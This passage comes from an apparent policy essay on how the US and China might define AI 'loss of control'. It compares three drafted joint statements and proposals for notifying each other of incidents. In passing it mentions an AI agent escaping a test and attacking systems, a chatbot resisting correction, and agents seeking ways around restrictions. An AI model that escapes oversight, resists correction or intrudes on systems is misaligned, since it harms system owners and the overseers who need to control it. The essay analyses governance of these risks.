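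American officials could make a similar defence without a filing system. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that Washington relies largely on voluntary commitments and existing agency powers. A government spokesman could point out that the chatbot's maker had signed the White House accord and hired an outside auditor.

In the other two cases, the AI system does what its users want, but a government might still allege that humans had lost control. A critic of autonomous weapons could say this about the warship's guns. A Chinese regulator could say it about the pamphlet because, as VOA notes, Beijing's idea of AI safety includes preventing politically sensitive content as well as stopping systems from escaping human control. If a joint statement used the bare phrase, Beijing could cite it to complain about an American chatbot's answers on Taiwan.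 Washington would reject the complaint, and the two sides would spend their time on the one case in the table that involves neither weapons nor misalignment.

### Agreeing on terms first

Several people in both countries want the two governments to define their terms before they promise anything more. Liu Chong, who directs a research centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), made one of the most specific proposals soon after the September summit. The Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, describes CICIR as linked to the Ministry of State Security. CICIR's researchers don't set policy, but Beijing is unlikely to find a proposal from such an institute unacceptable.

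Liu proposed that the two countries build a common understanding of new AI risks and a minimal system for managing them, one that would survive even if their technological competition grew worse. He thought they needed shared standards that governments, companies and researchers could all understand. According to Newspim, these should settle:

- at what point an AI system's independent behaviour becomes dangerous
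- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- when growing risk means that developers should slow down or stop training a model

The first two questions directly concern the intruding agent and the chatbot that resists correction. If the two governments agreed on the answers, they would find it much harder to avoid these cases by using another meaning of "human control". The third question would be the hardest to settle because the governments would have to agree on a point at which somebody must slow down, and neither has wanted a slowdown so far.

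Liu opposed fixed red lines because he thought the technology changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He argued that the two countries should instead adjust their response as the risk changes. They would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outside inspection. He also objected to a few companies effectively deciding how the world governs AI.

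Li Yan, a colleague at CICIR who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, puts more weight on limits. She wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that military uses of AI must have limits and that multilateral rules could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines for it. She also suggested that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. A joint exercise would be a practical test of whether the two sides meant the same thing by "loss of control", since each would have to decide whether to call the other.

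Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with Chinese state television, warned on 1 October that unless the two sides reach a shared understanding, the result may not be what each had in mind. It cited an old Chinese saying about an orange tree that bears sweet fruit south of the river and bitter fruit north of it. It wanted the two sides to agree on which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control, and it wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen to a government that fails to report.

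The same article shows how little the governments had settled by then. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time was very short in September, so the two sides mainly stated their attitudes and concerns and left specific questions for November.

American proposals overlap with the Chinese ones to a surprising degree. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls for an agreed way to define urgent safety concerns, which it links directly to keeping human control over AI. According to Zheng Youde, a commentator in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, it also proposes a hotline for urgent safety problems, a working group of officials, companies and researchers, and joint access to some alignment research where the gain in safety clearly outweighs the risk of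 spreading powerful capabilities.

In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly, a former White House and FBI official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, and his co-author Beall describe their unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. They argue that common cause with China on loss of control is a strategic choice and "not a concession". Experts began preparing the vocabulary before those talks. According to Xiao and colleagues, Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of their unofficial dialogue by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on terminology.

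Zheng adds a distinction that would help anyone drafting a definition. An AI agent's escape from a test is an observed fact, while estimates of how likely another escape is and how much damage it might do are judgments about risk. Whether to pause research is a policy choice. Two governments could agree to exchange the facts while still disagreeing about the risks and the policy. Zheng suspects that American companies may use safety warnings to strengthen their competitive position, yet he still wants the governments to cooperate on notification.

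Shared vocabulary may not be enough if the two sides worry about different things. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders mostly fear political and social harm, such as deepfakes of officials, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square, or unrest. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, reports that Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself but think the dangerous stage is far off. He sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, and he thinks fear of cyberattacks and runaway systems leaves room for cooperation.

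Chan's contrast has limits, since Xi has spoken of loss of control himself. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him telling an international AI conference in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI collected such statements to show that Beijing would cooperate, so its selection is one-sided. But the quotation means a joint text could mention loss of control without requiring Xi to adopt a foreign idea.

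### Three drafts

The three drafts below are invented to show how joint statements could differ in wording. The military draft adapts Bessent's remark after Shenzhen, and the last one draws on the proposals for notification.

1. **General.** "The two sides agree that AI must always remain under human control."
2. **Military only.** "The two sides agree that no major military operation will begin without a human decision."
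3. **Loss of control.** "Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they do not notice or cannot promptly stop it. If this leads to unauthorised access to computer systems in either country, or to serious harm there, the government of the country that developed the system will notify the other within 24 hours of learning of it."

| Draft | What it commits each government to | What outsiders could check | Which of the five cases it covers |
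|---|---|---|---|
| General | An aim, with no named actor, action or deadline | Almost nothing | Arguably all, certainly none |
| Military only | A procedure that armed forces can follow | Very little, unless an order leaks or an inquiry publishes it | None, unless a single missile interception counts as a major operation |
| Loss of control | A report on certain events, by a deadline | Whether a notice arrived in time, once an event becomes public | The intruding agent, and the resisting chatbot if it does serious harm |

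The general draft would be the easiest to sign. A government could cite it to object to one of its rival's AI systems, and the rival could cite it in response. Its main practical effect would be inside each government, where officials could use it to justify work they already wanted to do.

The military draft looks much firmer, and an army could obey it, but it covers none of the five cases as they stand. The ship's guns fire one defensive shot, which is hardly a major operation, and the officer does make a human decision. Like the Lima sentence, the draft would rule out something neither side has admitted to planning. It could still matter if commanders under time pressure were someday tempted to let software start an offensive. Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance because the evidence would be in classified orders.

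Only the third draft addresses misalignment, though it avoids the word. Its precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. Neither had to disclose how its weapons worked or concede that its safeguards were poor. Unlike the 2015 pledge on hacking, the agreement covered accidents as well as intentions.

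Small changes to the third draft's wording would considerably change what it covers. Without the words "do not notice", OpenAI could argue that it never lost control in July, because it blocked the test soon after it traced the attack. Because the draft covers harm "in either country", Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an attack by American agents on Hugging Face, an American company. American officials would probably resist that. If they limited the duty to harm in the other country, this attack, the most important incident of 2026, would not have qualified. Neither version would cover the break-in to the Australian portal.

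Experts differ on where to set the threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce early warnings, many of them trivial, while Chan's would produce few notices, most of them after the damage was done. Under the third draft, either threshold would trigger a notice, which would probably make the draft too demanding for a first agreement.

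Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that the incidents are either unexpected behaviour during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. Only the first kind is misalignment. A channel that did not separate them would cause difficulty, because a government reporting an accident wants help or understanding, while one reporting an attack is making an accusation. She thought news of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly.

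The greatest weakness of the third draft is that the 24 hours begin when the government learns of the event, which happens only if a company reports it. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The US government has only begun to look at this. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force set up on 4 October, has 120 days to assess the risks and benefits of AI and is expected to review incident-reporting systems, according to VOA. It has no regulatory power. China already requires incident reports, but Chinese officials would have to separate technical failures from forbidden content before passing any reports on.

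A duty to report problems can also discourage people from looking for them. A company that monitored its agents less closely would have less to disclose, and a government might prefer to hear about a problem late. A notice might also reveal to a rival which model can defeat which security system, and Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The third draft would still be easier to check than the others, because whenever a victim, a journalist or a security company uncovered an incident, both governments would know whether a notice had arrived. That check would miss incidents that nobody uncovered, just as any commercial theft that nobody detected after 2015 would have been missed.

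As Gilad Abiri points out in his Caixin article, notification works only after something has gone wrong. Even with perfect notification, the third draft would not require anyone to test a model, train it differently or keep the ability to switch it off.

### The case for a vague text

The most practical argument for a vague statement is that the two governments may be unable to agree on anything more precise. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The history of the Lima sentence supports him. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) says that a promise to keep AI away from nuclear decisions may sound easy, but notes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American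 risk-reduction proposals and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. If a promise that few reasonable people would oppose took so much effort, negotiating a definition of loss of control with a reporting deadline might take years.

A vague sentence can also give officials and researchers permission to work on a subject. The experts who have spent years trying to set up an incident channel needed their leaders to mention it before governments would act. The two founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation that brings AI safety experts and diplomats together, told Yuyuan Tantian that the September agreement on a channel was a positive step but only the first. By then they were discussing with Chinese and American colleagues how laboratories in the two countries might report incidents to each other. A 1972 text that settled nothing about Taiwan similarly made it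 easier for the two governments to deal with each other on other matters.

Liu Chong's argument against fixed red lines also applies to precise definitions, since a definition drafted around the agents of 2026 might miss the failures of 2028. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, written before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) said that talks should lay the groundwork for a common understanding, not negotiate specific outcomes. They count alignment techniques among the countermeasures that experts in both countries already recognise, so they expected the substance to come up in discussion even if no text mentioned it.

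### The reply

These arguments are good reasons to accept a vague sentence as a beginning, but weaker reasons to be satisfied with it. The dispute over Taiwan's status could be left unresolved because it did no harm in itself as long as both governments left it alone. A misaligned AI system can do harm even if both governments leave the question of control alone. Developers will go on training more capable agents whatever the communiqué leaves open, and an agent that is looking for a way around its restrictions isn't bound by an agreement between governments.

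Ambiguity also does the most harm in an emergency. Suppose that AI agents from an American laboratory enter the computers of a Chinese port and the cranes stop. An official in Washington has to decide within hours whether to tell Beijing. If the only agreed text is the general sentence, she may reasonably conclude that it doesn't oblige her to do anything, especially while the company still insists it has the agents under control. Officials in Beijing, who see only that somebody in America has shut down a port, may conclude that they are under attack. The incident channel is meant to prevent this, but without a threshold for using it, the official on duty has to decide whether to report the incident.

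A reassuring sentence may also reduce the pressure to go further. A minister who has promised human control can tell parliament or the press that his government has dealt with the matter. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Vague promises could encourage governments to wait for such an error before acting, on civilian as well as military systems.

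The Lima sentence is the closest test of whether officials build on a short joint text after agreeing to it. In the year and a half that followed, the two governments published no joint definition of human control over nuclear decisions. It isn't an entirely fair test, because Trump's administration had no stake in Biden's wording. But Trump's successor could likewise decline to build on a general sentence about AI agreed under Trump.

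The 1972 and 2015 texts suggest a way to keep the advantages of vagueness while reducing its drawbacks. In both, the governments paired the disputed words with something more definite, a troop withdrawal in 1972 and meetings and a hotline in 2015. Trump and Xi could sign the general sentence in Miami and, in the same document, instruct their officials to agree on a list of reportable incidents by a fixed date. The list could start with one item, such as an AI agent that enters a computer system in the other country without its operators' permission. Neither president would have to accept the word "misalignment", give up a weapon or change a rule on chatbots.
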